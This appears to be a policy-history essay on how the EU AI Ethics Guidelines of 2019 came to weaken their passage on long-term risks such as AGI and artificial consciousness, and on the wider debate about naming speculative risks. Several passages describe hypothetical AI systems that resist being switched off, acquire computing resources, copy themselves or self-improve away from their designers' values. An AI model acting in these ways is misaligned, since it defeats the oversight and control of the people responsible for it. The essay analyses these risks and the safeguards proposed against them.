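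The experts therefore had to settle the matter quickly among themselves. Four of the nine meetings they held before adopting the Guidelines took place between late January and 19 March 2019. Metzinger (2019), a set of slides for a panel on 19 March, includes the timetable. On 14 February the group was to aim for consensus in principle on the first two chapters, and later that month on the assessment list. It was to settle the outstanding points and finish the document on 18 and 19 March, and the Commission was to receive it on 20 March.

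The longer-term passage was in the draft's first chapter, so on this schedule the group should have roughly agreed on it by mid-February. But Smuha reports that members were still arguing about AGI and moral agents in the last hour of the final meeting, a day before the delivery date. No other point caused as much discussion. In slides dated the last day of that meeting, Metzinger called the Guidelines short-sighted and listed AGI and artificial consciousness among their "unsolved issues".

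Smuha also explains that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks, but the group disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. This explains much of the final wording, since the group could agree on a general sentence in favour of assessing long-term concerns but not on a list of examples.

The consensus rule encouraged this kind of solution because it applied to the Guidelines as a whole. According to a statement on the first page, members do not necessarily agree with every sentence. Members who disliked the longer-term passage, or thought it far too weak, could therefore sign without endorsing it. All the members signed, including Tallinn and Metzinger, and nobody used the right to file a dissenting opinion.

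Members may have been dissatisfied with the paragraph even though none dissented, because dissenting on it would have meant refusing to sign the whole document. That was a lot to ask of a member who cared about AGI but approved of most of the rest. In an article in *Der Tagesspiegel*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

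Klöver and Fanta report that the pressure went further, and that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns remained in the document. Klöver and Fanta do not say who told them this. The only member they quote on long-term risk is Metzinger, who wanted to keep the passage, and the article contains no comment from Dignum or Floridi. This serious claim is therefore second-hand and may reflect one side's view of a heated argument.

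It is not implausible. Floridi's project had supplied the draft's five principles, and by Metzinger's count the group had only four philosophers. If Floridi had left over the content of the ethics guidelines, it would have embarrassed both the group and the Commission, so a credible threat to leave could have had more influence than a vote. On the other hand, the AI4People paper, which Dignum and Floridi both co-wrote, mentioned recursive self-improvement as a threat only a few weeks before the draft appeared. The paper was summarising other people's principles there, so this does not prove that Dignum and Floridi shared the worry, but it suggests that they were willing to mention the subject in some contexts.

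The report also fits Smuha's observation that the dividing lines on AGI "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". The best-documented disagreement about the passage is between academics, since Dignum, Floridi and Metzinger all worked at universities. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission and defends its work, so she had some reason to play down conflict between industry and everyone else. But the two journalists, who are much more critical of industry's role, describe the same pattern.

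### The April 2019 wording

The group kept the heading and cut the text to four sentences and two footnotes. It also moved the list of critical concerns from the first chapter, where it came just before the requirements, to a section after the assessment list. Smuha describes this as a last section of examples, and it also covers beneficial uses of AI. A practitioner can now work through the principles, requirements and assessment questions without reaching the concerns.

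| Element | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among members | A notice above the passage: "highly controversial" | A footnote: "some" accept the examples, "many others" find them unrealistic |
| Status of the concerns | "Identified", but speculative | "Hypothesized" |
| Probability | May be very low | Uncertain |
| Harm | Could in some instances be very high | High impact |
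| Timing | Seems to be the very distant future | No estimate; the examples do not exist at present |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | Five, in a footnote |
| Definitions of the examples | A footnote for each | None |
| Loss of alignment with human values | Possible in a self-improving AGI | Absent |
| Probability of a black swan | Not computable by scientific methods | Open to estimation, with high uncertainty |
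| Action | Keep in consideration; invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep in consideration; carry out "regular assessments" |

Replacing "identified" with "hypothesized" changed little, because the experts had already described the concerns as speculative in the draft. The new verb mostly combines the two phrases. Some of the other changes favour people who worry about AGI. The group dropped its statements that the probability may be very low and that the technologies seem to belong to the very distant future. It kept its statements that the impact is high and the development uncertain, which people at the Future of Life Institute could readily have endorsed.

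The new footnote on black swans also makes the argument more consistent than it was in the draft. If people can estimate a probability, even roughly, they can at least compare a range of outcomes with the cost of acting.

Moving the examples to a footnote did more damage. In the main text, the group now recommends regular assessments of "these" concerns without naming any. In the footnote, it lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI, and notes that many people consider them unrealistic. The passage gives readers who share that view no other examples of what to assess.

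The two additions are superintelligence and transformative AI, a term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Both are common in writing about long-term risk, so the longer list was probably a concession to members who wanted to keep the subject in the document. But it also applied the charge of being unrealistic to more ideas. Transformative AI does not have to be conscious, moral or even general, because a collection of narrow systems could have the same effect. The experts had themselves called AI "one of the most transformative forces of our time" near the start of the draft's summary. They used the word more loosely there, but the two claims are fairly similar.

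The experts also changed how they described their disagreement. In December they wrote only that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns, without indicating the size of each camp. In April they contrasted "some" with "many others". They published no count, so these words may reflect a real majority or only how the experts negotiated one sentence. If the sceptics had a majority, the consensus rule may have helped the passage survive, because they could have removed it in a vote.

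The definitions mattered most for readers new to the subject. The draft footnote on AGI gave a reason for concern, which was that goals might change as one system builds the next. The final footnote names AGI but omits self-improvement and alignment, so a civil servant who read only the April version would not learn why anyone thought AGI dangerous. Someone who already considered the idea science fiction would find no reason there to reconsider.

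The group also weakened the recommendation. Investing in research can produce new knowledge, whereas an assessment may only review what people already know. In the invented example above, a committee that met every year without funding any research would keep estimating the same 5% chance that the technology was dangerous. Still, the word "regular" adds a requirement for repeated work, since one grant for one study would have satisfied the draft. Neither version specifies who should do the work, how often, or with what money.

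The final text still has the heading on long-term risks and the advice to keep the concerns in consideration and assess them regularly. Klöver and Fanta are therefore wrong to write that the section "disappeared completely", and a few lines later they themselves quote the footnote, which they describe as all that is left. Their mistake is understandable, because everything that made the draft passage specific had gone from the main text.

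Metzinger used similarly strong words, saying that the "genuine normative substance at the level of long-term risks" had been "destroyed" (quoted in Häggström, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Häggström, the statistician who had debated with Metzinger at the European Parliament in 2017, shared his disappointment. The two had worked together on material for the Guidelines late in the drafting, and none of it reached the final version.

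## What existential-risk researchers did inside and outside the group

Klöver and Fanta connect the longer-term passage with Metzinger, not with Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to found two organisations that work on its subject. Metzinger's main worry about the distant future was not extinction. Outside the group, researchers at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded sent the experts a detailed response to the draft that did not mention the passage.

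### Tallinn's membership

Tallinn was a former investor in and director of DeepMind, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from his time in the group. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was openly trying to build general AI.

In the Guidelines, the group listed Tallinn under Ambient Sound Investments, an investment firm in which he was a partner, rather than under CSER or the Future of Life Institute, so the list did not show his connection to existential-risk research. Nine members, including Metzinger but not Tallinn, served as rapporteurs for the Guidelines. The other members could still comment on drafts and speak at meetings.

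The Leverhulme biography and *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), published by the Singapore conference SCAI, record only that Tallinn was a member of the group, not what he said at those meetings. His signature on the final text does not show what he argued for either, because he could have signed after fighting for the longer-term passage, opposing it, or spending his time on something else.

It is also unclear whether Tallinn had staff to help him. Before joining the Future of Life Institute, Risto Uuk supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that assists researchers in the field. His Foresight Institute speaker biography mentions this work but does not link it to Tallinn or the expert group.

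### Metzinger, Häggström and two different worries

Metzinger's influence is easier to trace. As a rapporteur he helped write the text, and he defended sub-section 5.5 and also influenced the rest of the draft's list of critical concerns. The only academic publication that the High-Level Expert Group on AI cited in that list is a code of conduct for virtual reality, which Metzinger wrote with Michael Madary in 2016. The group cited it to support a warning about androids that people might mistake for humans.

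His main long-term worry was artificial suffering, which can occur without any danger to people. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a customer-service program that feels distress whenever a caller shouts at it, and nobody has noticed. The program does what its owner wants, anyone can switch it off, and humanity is safe. Human extinction could also occur without artificial suffering, if an AGI with no feelings killed everyone.

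The remedies also differ. The ban Metzinger wanted on research towards conscious machines would not stop a laboratory from building an AGI that feels nothing. Most existential-risk researchers want to keep AI systems under human control, which would not help the customer-service program.

People who care most about suffering may not regard extinction as the worst outcome. In a Swedish blog post of November 2017, Häggström wrote that existential-risk researchers easily assume it is, but that there might be reason to question this, because humanity could instead spread through space and fill it with extreme suffering. He had been discussing the subject at a two-month research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg, and in a taxi in Brussels with Pinker and Metzinger the day before their event at the European Parliament. In the taxi, Häggström doubted that people's wish to go on living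 proves that their lives are mostly good. Pinker replied that nobody can be mistaken about whether they are suffering, and Metzinger had begun to defend Häggström's side when the ride ended.

Metzinger, the rapporteur, was concerned first with machine suffering, but he also took seriously the usual worry that AGI might endanger people. Both concerns support the draft's request for more research, but his priority gave him less reason to spell out how an AGI might cause harm to people. This may be part of why artificial consciousness comes first among the draft's three examples and extinction does not appear.

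Häggström could have supplied the argument missing from the draft footnote on AGI, which stops at the loss of alignment. In a March 2018 post, he described his chapter in Parliament's collection as a sketch of why the wrong kind of AI breakthrough might be an existential risk. The chapter introduces a theory by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps towards them. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach if the system is switched off. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist interference even if its final goal were harmless, such as proving theorems.

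Häggström was not a member of the group. He commented on the draft in January 2019 and later wrote text with Metzinger, without success. He did not say which passages they worked on, so the argument about instrumental goals may never have reached the other members.

### The submission from Cambridge

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) responded to the consultation. They introduced the centre to the expert group as one that "studies the security implications of emerging technologies". According to CSER's *About us* page, its founders' aim was "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". Both descriptions are accurate, but the one given to the expert group would not have alarmed people who considered AGI science fiction.

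They began by singling out robustness and safety from the draft's ten requirements. A robust system is secure and copes with errors, and a safe one does not harm its users, resources or the environment. They compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe for its users. They thought these two requirements differed from the others and worked best as "stand-alone requirements".

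The distinction between robustness and safety matters for loss of control. The hypothetical data-centre system described earlier is robust, since it is hard to hack and never breaks down, but it is not safe. Its robustness makes matters worse, because a fragile system with the wrong goal would be easier to stop. The final text merged the two into one requirement, "technical robustness and safety", but kept it separate from the other six, so the group followed the advice only in part.

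The experts had asked the public what other technical or non-technical methods could help to achieve trustworthy AI. Avin and Belfield devoted most of their submission to this question and proposed fifteen methods. They took most of them from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report they had written with colleagues from universities and industry. It examined how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might use AI over the next five years. The table compares seven of the proposals with the final Guidelines.

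| Proposal | Precedent in the submission | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Cybersecurity and military practice | Included, as an option |
| Confidential reporting of vulnerabilities | Disclosure of software flaws to those affected before publication | In part: rewards for outsiders who find and responsibly report flaws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Included |
| Formal verification | A compiler and an operating-system kernel | Absent |
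| Monitoring of hardware, talent, code and data | Fissile materials and chemical plants | Absent |
| Risk assessment before publishing research | Biotechnology and computer security | Absent |
| Access through a central provider | Commercial services such as image recognition | Absent |

In red teaming, a developer asks security experts to attack its system so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. In formal verification, engineers specify what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code obeys this specification for every possible input. Formal verification had worked for seL4, the small core of an operating system, and Avin and Belfield suggested applying it to AI.

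A proof of this kind covers only what the specification states. Engineers might prove that the data-centre system can never open an account with an outside supplier of computing power, but only if they had thought to forbid it. They could not prove that the system has good goals, because nobody knows how to write "good goals" as a mathematical formula.

Monitoring was the most ambitious proposal. Avin and Belfield thought it might be feasible "under certain circumstances" to track the inputs to AI, including specialised chips, much as inspectors track fissile material. Inspectors track that material because it is scarce and essential to nuclear weapons. Unlike the Guidelines' assessment list, a monitoring scheme for AI could detect unreported dangerous projects and cover many competing laboratories at once. But it would need a public authority with legal powers, so it did not fit easily into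 voluntary guidelines for practitioners.

In pre-publication risk assessment, researchers consider what would happen if a capability became widely available, and decide on that basis how much to publish. Access through a central provider applies a similar idea to products. Customers use a system without receiving its technical details, and the provider can limit how fast they use it or cut off anyone who misuses it. Companies later sold access to large language models in much this way.

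The overlap with the final text does not prove that the experts took anything from Cambridge. Red teaming was standard practice in computer security, and several members worked for technology companies that used it. Other commenters also wanted more attention to security. CISPA, a German research centre, asked the experts in its *Comments on the "Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI"* (2019) to make IT security a separate requirement, and considered robustness only a part of it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), an American digital-rights group, warned that malicious people could misuse openly available models, and proposed asking developers how several AI systems might affect one another. Neither organisation commented on sub-section 5.5.

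### Other responses on long-term risk

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, wanted the sub-section removed. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* called the concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and gave the risks from AGI as its example. It quoted Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, who compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, to that of "accidentally building the space station from Legos".

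Versace's comparison works well against the idea that AGI will appear by accident, but less well against the draft, since several laboratories were trying to build AGI on purpose. In the same response, the Center for Data Innovation objected to the phrase "designed by humans" in the experts' definition of AI, because many companies wanted machine-learning systems that could build other machine-learning systems, as Google's AutoML did. The two comments do not contradict each other, because AutoML produced narrow models and did not design its own successor. But systems like AutoML make self-improving AI harder to dismiss as fiction.

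As a fallback, the think tank asked the experts to add a similar sub-section on the long-term benefits of unforeseeable advances if they kept this one. The request was fair, and some people worried about extinction would have agreed with it. Brundage had argued in Parliament's collection, as Häggström summarises it, that if AI does not destroy humanity or trap it in some permanent disaster, the outcome could be very good.

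CEC, a European association of managers, objected to a different part of the sub-section. In its draft response, *AI ethics guidelines* (2019), CEC rejected any view that accepts the possibility of artificial consciousness or gives rights to technical objects. It considered such a view contrary to a human-centred approach. CEC was objecting to Metzinger's worry and did not mention AGI.

On safety, the same managers wanted the experts to adopt the precautionary principle, which calls for measures against morally unacceptable harm even when the harm is uncertain. The definition CEC quoted covers harm that is "serious and effectively irreversible" or unfair to future generations. Human extinction would be both, so the managers had, apparently without intending to, supplied a better argument for precautions against AGI than the experts had given in the draft.

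The Conference of European Churches (2019), which represents 114 Orthodox, Protestant and Anglican churches, held that the longer-term questions go beyond law and concern human nature, especially where machines might be conscious or make moral decisions. It wanted churches to be consulted on these questions and called religions "an indispensable interlocutor". It took no position on whether the sub-section should stay and did not discuss AGI, but it wanted developers to ask how a system would affect future generations.

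The European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* calls it "highly alarming" that the group could not reach a consensus on threats "as basic as the ones listed", and suggests that economic interests were to blame. The federation was defending the other items on the list, although its complaint reads like strong support for sub-section 5.5. Under the heading "Long term risks", it discussed biased algorithms, commercial influence on medical treatment and autonomous weapons, and it never mentioned AGI or conscious machines.

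An official would have had trouble counting these responses as for or against including AGI. The think tank clearly opposed including it, while the managers, churches and humanists all wrote about long-term concerns without mentioning AGI.

### The choice to argue from security

The response from Cambridge did not express support either. Avin and Belfield wrote nothing about sub-section 5.5, AGI or long-term risk, although the experts had asked twice for views on these points. They came closest to these topics in their last proposal, for more balanced stories about AI research. They named two popular stories with "obvious shortcomings", the dystopian "robot apocalypse" and the utopian "automation boon", and suggested that "dual-use", meaning technology that can be used for good or bad, might be more productive.

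With this approach, nobody had to believe in AGI to see why red teaming was useful, and the precedents showed that similar measures had already worked elsewhere. Avin and Belfield could also cite the EU's own December 2018 plan on AI, which called for a better understanding of how to protect AI from attack and prevent its abuse. Several of their methods would also help against loss of control. For example, a red team might discover that the data-centre system can copy itself, and a worried engineer could report it without fear of dismissal.

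But an argument about misuse covers only the danger from people with bad intentions. Access controls keep criminals away from a powerful model, but they don't stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal for an honest owner. The earlier report also covered only five years, so it left out the developments that the experts had described as very distant. CSER's submission therefore did not defend the part of the draft closest to CSER's founding purpose, which the Center for Data Innovation was asking the experts to delete.

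Avin and Belfield's "robot apocalypse" remark may have made this slightly worse. A member who wanted to remove the sub-section could have quoted it and truthfully added that they worked at a centre for the study of existential risk, though there is no sign that anyone did. They were criticising a popular story, not the draft, and they criticised the optimistic story equally.

They gave no reason for their silence. They may have thought practical proposals would get a better hearing, or they may have kept to their own expertise, since most of Belfield's work concerns the security implications of AI, according to the Foresight Institute. A paragraph from them supporting sub-section 5.5 would probably not have saved the draft wording, because the members were deeply divided. But it could have given the members a short explanation of how a misaligned AGI might cause harm.

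## The arguments for and against naming speculative risks

Several members of the expert group published their views on superintelligence and the future of AI, some of them years before the group met. Luciano Floridi had ridiculed the fear of superintelligence since 2015. Virginia Dignum and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, wrote books on AI ethics that deal mostly with systems people already use. Thomas Metzinger, another member, argued for taking the distant dangers seriously, as did Olle Häggström, who was not in the group. These writings contain fuller arguments than either version of the Guidelines, though they do not show what anyone said in the meetings.

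### Plausibility

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi criticised two camps. "Singularitarians" believe that a superintelligence is coming and may dominate humanity, while "AItheists" insist that no machine could ever be intelligent. His case against the Singularitarians comes to this:

1. The fact that an idea contains no contradiction is not a reason to prepare for it.
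2. Nobody has any idea how to begin building a truly intelligent machine, partly because people understand so little about their own brains.
3. Superintelligence is therefore logically possible but "utterly implausible".
4. So people should not spend their time worrying about it.

Floridi's example for the first premise was an unknown relative who has just died and left you $10 million. This is possible, but nobody should plan around it. He also distrusted extrapolation, and borrowed a joke from *The Economist* that because the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, turkeys would be as big as people in another 150 years. In a *Financial Times* article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he granted Stephen Hawking's point that full AI could end the human race, but added that so could the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

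Floridi also complained that believers in superintelligence never specify what it would be or when it would arrive. The final Guidelines are more open to this complaint than the draft, because they name superintelligence without defining it.

An early reply in The Next Web (2016) defended Tallinn by name, along with Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. It argued that something may still happen even if it has not happened yet. But it relied on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which is the kind of trend that Floridi's example of the turkeys was meant to discredit.

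Häggström (2024) gives a better answer in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, arguing that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error and that it would be strange if the result were the best intelligence possible. Engineers can imitate that process and also have the brain as a template. This makes superintelligence more than a logical possibility, since physical processes have already produced intelligence once. The argument does not show when engineers might succeed, which Häggström treats as a separate premise.

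Floridi's account of machines also weakens his conclusion. He held that they outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". If so, a machine with no understanding might also learn to do AI research, rent computers and avoid being switched off. The data-centre system described earlier needs only these abilities to be dangerous. The draft's concern about AGI would therefore still stand even if Floridi were right that nobody knows how to build a thinking machine.

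Peter Bentley, the computer scientist who debated with Häggström and Metzinger at the European Parliament, argued that the need for testing would prevent rapid progress in AI. A machine with 100 inputs that can each take ten values can face 10<sup>100</sup> different situations, and Bentley thought developers would have to test an advanced AI on all of them. Häggström replied in a 2018 blog post that every engineering project, including Microsoft Word, makes do with partial testing. The number of situations is a better argument for caution than against rapid progress, because developers will release advanced systems after testing them in only a tiny fraction of possible situations.

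Bentley also claimed to speak for the people who build AI. Häggström answered that AI experts were deeply divided, and named Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan as leading researchers who took the danger seriously. He also doubted that building AI makes someone good at predicting its future, since nobody expects farmers to be the best forecasters of agriculture. Metzinger quoted a rule for such disagreements from a policy paper by the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin, which said that where experts do not agree, nobody should be too confident of their own opinion "either way". Because the rule also applies to confident predictions of doom, it supports the draft's request for research better than it supports either camp's forecast.

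According to the same policy paper, expensive precautions against an improbable risk can be justified if enough is at stake. Floridi could reply that higher stakes do not make a risk more likely, just as a large inheritance does not make the unknown relative more likely to exist. Advocates of naming speculative risks therefore need a threshold of plausibility, which the draft lacked. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) adopts one for artificial consciousness, citing the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. They argue that a risk is worth considering even at a probability well below 0.1%, and that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is well above that.

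### Responsibility

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Dignum treats AI systems as artefacts that people design for purposes people choose. Coeckelbergh likewise reserves responsibility for humans in a 2020 article on explainable AI. Applied to the longer-term passage, their view supports this argument:

1. Only people and organisations can be responsible for what an AI system does.
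2. A text about machines with goals or moral judgments of their own makes the machines look like responsible agents.
3. Companies and governments then find it easier to blame the machine, or to present its arrival as inevitable.
4. Guidelines meant to hold people to account should therefore leave such machines out.

An insurer whose software overcharges disabled customers would much rather blame an "autonomous" algorithm than its managers. Dignum discussed inevitability again in a 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Floridi made a similar point, writing that "we are and shall remain for the foreseeable future the problem".

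Metzinger agrees with the first premise. In his newspaper article on the Guidelines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprints in part, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. He disagrees about what follows from it. The draft listed artificial moral agents because they might make it hard to hold anyone responsible. People who warn about a risk do not excuse those who create it, and are usually asking them to address it.

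His proposals also only make sense if people can choose not to develop AGI. He wanted the EU to ban some research and to give scientists a code of conduct, and he praised the influenza researchers who voluntarily paused experiments that could have made viruses spread more easily.

There is little evidence for the second premise, which is about how readers react. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, warns that institutions may overstate a system's independence and obscure the human decisions behind it. It lists the effect of anthropomorphic language on debates about future risks as a subject for further research. The objection is strongest against the phrase "artificial moral agent", which does sound like something that can be held responsible. It is weaker against the footnote on AGI, where the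 experts worried about what designers might fail to control.

### Credibility

The objection about credibility comes less from the philosophers than from industry-friendly commentators. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that wanted sub-section 5.5 removed, thought a negative tone might put students off careers in AI, and that the Guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". A fuller version of the argument would be:

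1. A voluntary guide is useful only if practitioners take it seriously.
2. Many practitioners consider AGI science fiction.
3. If they find it in the guide, they will take the rest less seriously.
4. The guide should therefore leave it out.

Häggström answers the charge of science fiction in a 2024 essay by arguing that someone in 1920 would have laughed at the idea of a moon landing in 1969, and someone in 1980 at a description of smartphones. These examples show that a prediction can sound like science fiction and still come true, but not that such predictions are likely to, because Häggström chose ones that did. Floridi's essay lists expert predictions that did not come true.

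There is little direct evidence for the third premise. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) described all five of the draft's critical concerns to its readers. It listed conscious machines and self-improving AGI after autonomous weapons and gave no sign of finding them funny. One summary proves little, but the objection is about readers like these, lawyers who advise companies.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer some support for the sceptics. They tested AI messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raised more concern. They also argue that campaigns built on extinction have not kept the public engaged. But they studied campaigning, where a message has a few seconds to work. Their result supports putting near-term harms first in a document, as the experts did, but doesn't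 justify omitting other risks.

The April 2019 wording may have been the worst choice for credibility, both with readers who think AGI absurd and with those who take it seriously, because it mentions AGI but adds that many of the experts consider it unrealistic.

### Attention

Floridi's essay also contains the objection that has lasted longest. He called the fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", a preoccupation of rich countries that had forgotten about famine, poverty and environmental disasters. Catelijne Muller had made a milder version of this complaint in 2017. Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* (2020) reflects similar priorities, with an early chapter on superintelligence and Frankenstein stories followed by much more on privacy, bias, responsibility and work. The argument has four steps:

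1. Public attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Stories about extinction attract more of them than the evidence justifies.
3. What goes to extinction is lost to harms that AI is already causing.
4. Policymakers should therefore not encourage such stories.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make the same argument in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They also suspect the motives of technology executives, who give many of the loudest warnings and whose companies profit from AI and might prefer a debate about the distant future. But they do not measure the diversion they describe, and they end by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that includes extinction along with other concerns.

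*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests, premise by premise, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. The paper gives a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in more money, proponents would still have to show that this left less attention for bias or privacy.

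Häggström compares two models of attention, one in which the total is fixed and one in which it can grow. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 10 on extinction and 90 on present harms. If the total is fixed, spending 20 hours on extinction leaves 80 for present harms. But if alarm about extinction persuades the parliament to spend 140 hours on AI, it can spend 30 on extinction and 110 on present harms. Deciding which model is closer to the truth requires evidence.

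### What the experiments found

The largest test so far supports the second model, at least for individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a summary by the Zurich research network DIZH. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm, or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present problems.

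Häggström summarises two earlier studies with similar findings. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on problems such as bias. The other study tracked measures of attention and funding after two open letters about extinction in spring 2023, and found that AI ethics gained over the rest of the year. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may have contributed little to the gain.

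How a survey asks the question matters too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks, and each chose the three out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choices were these:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
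| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%, and even the most popular received only about twice that. An expert could add one risk only by dropping another, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants could become more worried about every risk at once.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. An institution can be more like the experts with three choices than the people reading headlines. In the expert group, for example, the last hour that members spent on AGI was unavailable for facial recognition, but the sceptics' objections took up part of that hour. A short passage that nobody contested would have taken the group almost no time.

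### AlgorithmWatch's criticism

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes an argument about institutions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how people argue about them.

The first criticism concerns technological determinism. If everyone assumes that AGI is coming, politicians ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should be allowed to. This resembles the objection about responsibility. It is a fair criticism of much writing about AI, though less so of Metzinger's.

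Loi and colleagues next criticize false precision. Some existential-risk researchers multiply a guessed probability by the number of people who might live in the future. Suppose there could be 10 trillion such people. A 1% risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, and a policy certain to save 100 million people today counts for a thousandth of that. Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is only an opinion, and that the large number makes it look like a measurement. They add that such calculations falsely appear neutral because everybody opposes extinction, while leaving out human dignity and other rights because these aren't expressed as numbers.

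These are good reasons to distrust this kind of calculation, but the draft Guidelines did not contain one. Häggström has become less keen on arguments about future generations. In 2024 he thought it simpler to tell people that they and their families might die within years. A government that cares only about the rights of people now alive would still have a reason to prevent those deaths.

Loi and colleagues argue that the story told about AI risk influences where resources go. As evidence, they report that Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This shows that a rich funder took the danger seriously, but not that it would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination.

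### Acting before the technology exists

Someone who accepts that a risk is real and does not distract anyone may still think it can wait. Metzinger answers that law moves more slowly than technology, so politicians who wait for a clear danger will be too late. He calls this the pacing gap. In his April 2019 newspaper article, which Häggström quotes, Metzinger wrote that the chance to control the future of AI even partially would be gone "in a few years' time".

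In 1980, the British researcher David Collingridge described a now well-known difficulty with acting early. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what to change. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and change is expensive. A detailed law on AGI written in 2019 would probably have regulated the wrong things. The draft avoided most of this difficulty by asking for research, which is useful early because people know so little. The difficulty applies more to Metzinger's own proposal for a ban until 2050.

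### Was "unrealistic" a fair judgment?

Whether talk of AGI distracts people is a separate question from whether AGI is realistic. A real danger can draw attention away from others, as a pandemic does in a hospital, and people can read about an imaginary danger without neglecting anything.

The final footnote says that many consider the examples unrealistic, which could have meant several things in April 2019. It was true that no such systems existed, but the sceptics had no good evidence that they were impossible. The most defensible reading is that AGI would not arrive within the 10 to 15 years that EU lawmakers usually plan for. Many researchers would have agreed, but without much confidence. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020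 report, which Häggström considers the most ambitious analysis of its time, gave a median date about three decades away, with a spread wide enough to leave a substantial chance of an earlier one. "Unrealistic" was therefore too strong, and "unlikely before 2030" would have been a fair summary of the evidence.

According to Häggström, forecasts had often shrunk to less than ten years by 2024, especially near the leading laboratories. He proposed dropping the label "long-term" for something that many experts expected within the decade. But one respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", while another thought the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible.

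The judgment has held up poorly for AGI and transformative AI. In late 2026, general-purpose systems carry out long, skilled tasks with little supervision. They also do a growing share of the research in the laboratories that build them, an ability on which the argument about recursive self-improvement depends. People still disagree about whether any system deserves the name AGI and how far beyond human ability the next ones will go, but a government could no longer leave the subject out of its planning as unrealistic. This progress does not prove the draft's warning that a self-improving system would lose its designers' values.

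Artificial consciousness is harder to judge. In 2025 Metzinger recalled that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed the topic in 2019, and wrote, "Now it is everywhere." But he also wrote that science still has no widely accepted theory of consciousness, so the increased discussion does not show that the evidence has grown. The most immediate risk he now sees is that large numbers of people will believe that machines are conscious when they very probably are not. That belief can harm people's mental health even if no machine ever becomes conscious, so a subject the sceptics thought too remote has produced a near-term problem.

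### Proposals for a middle way

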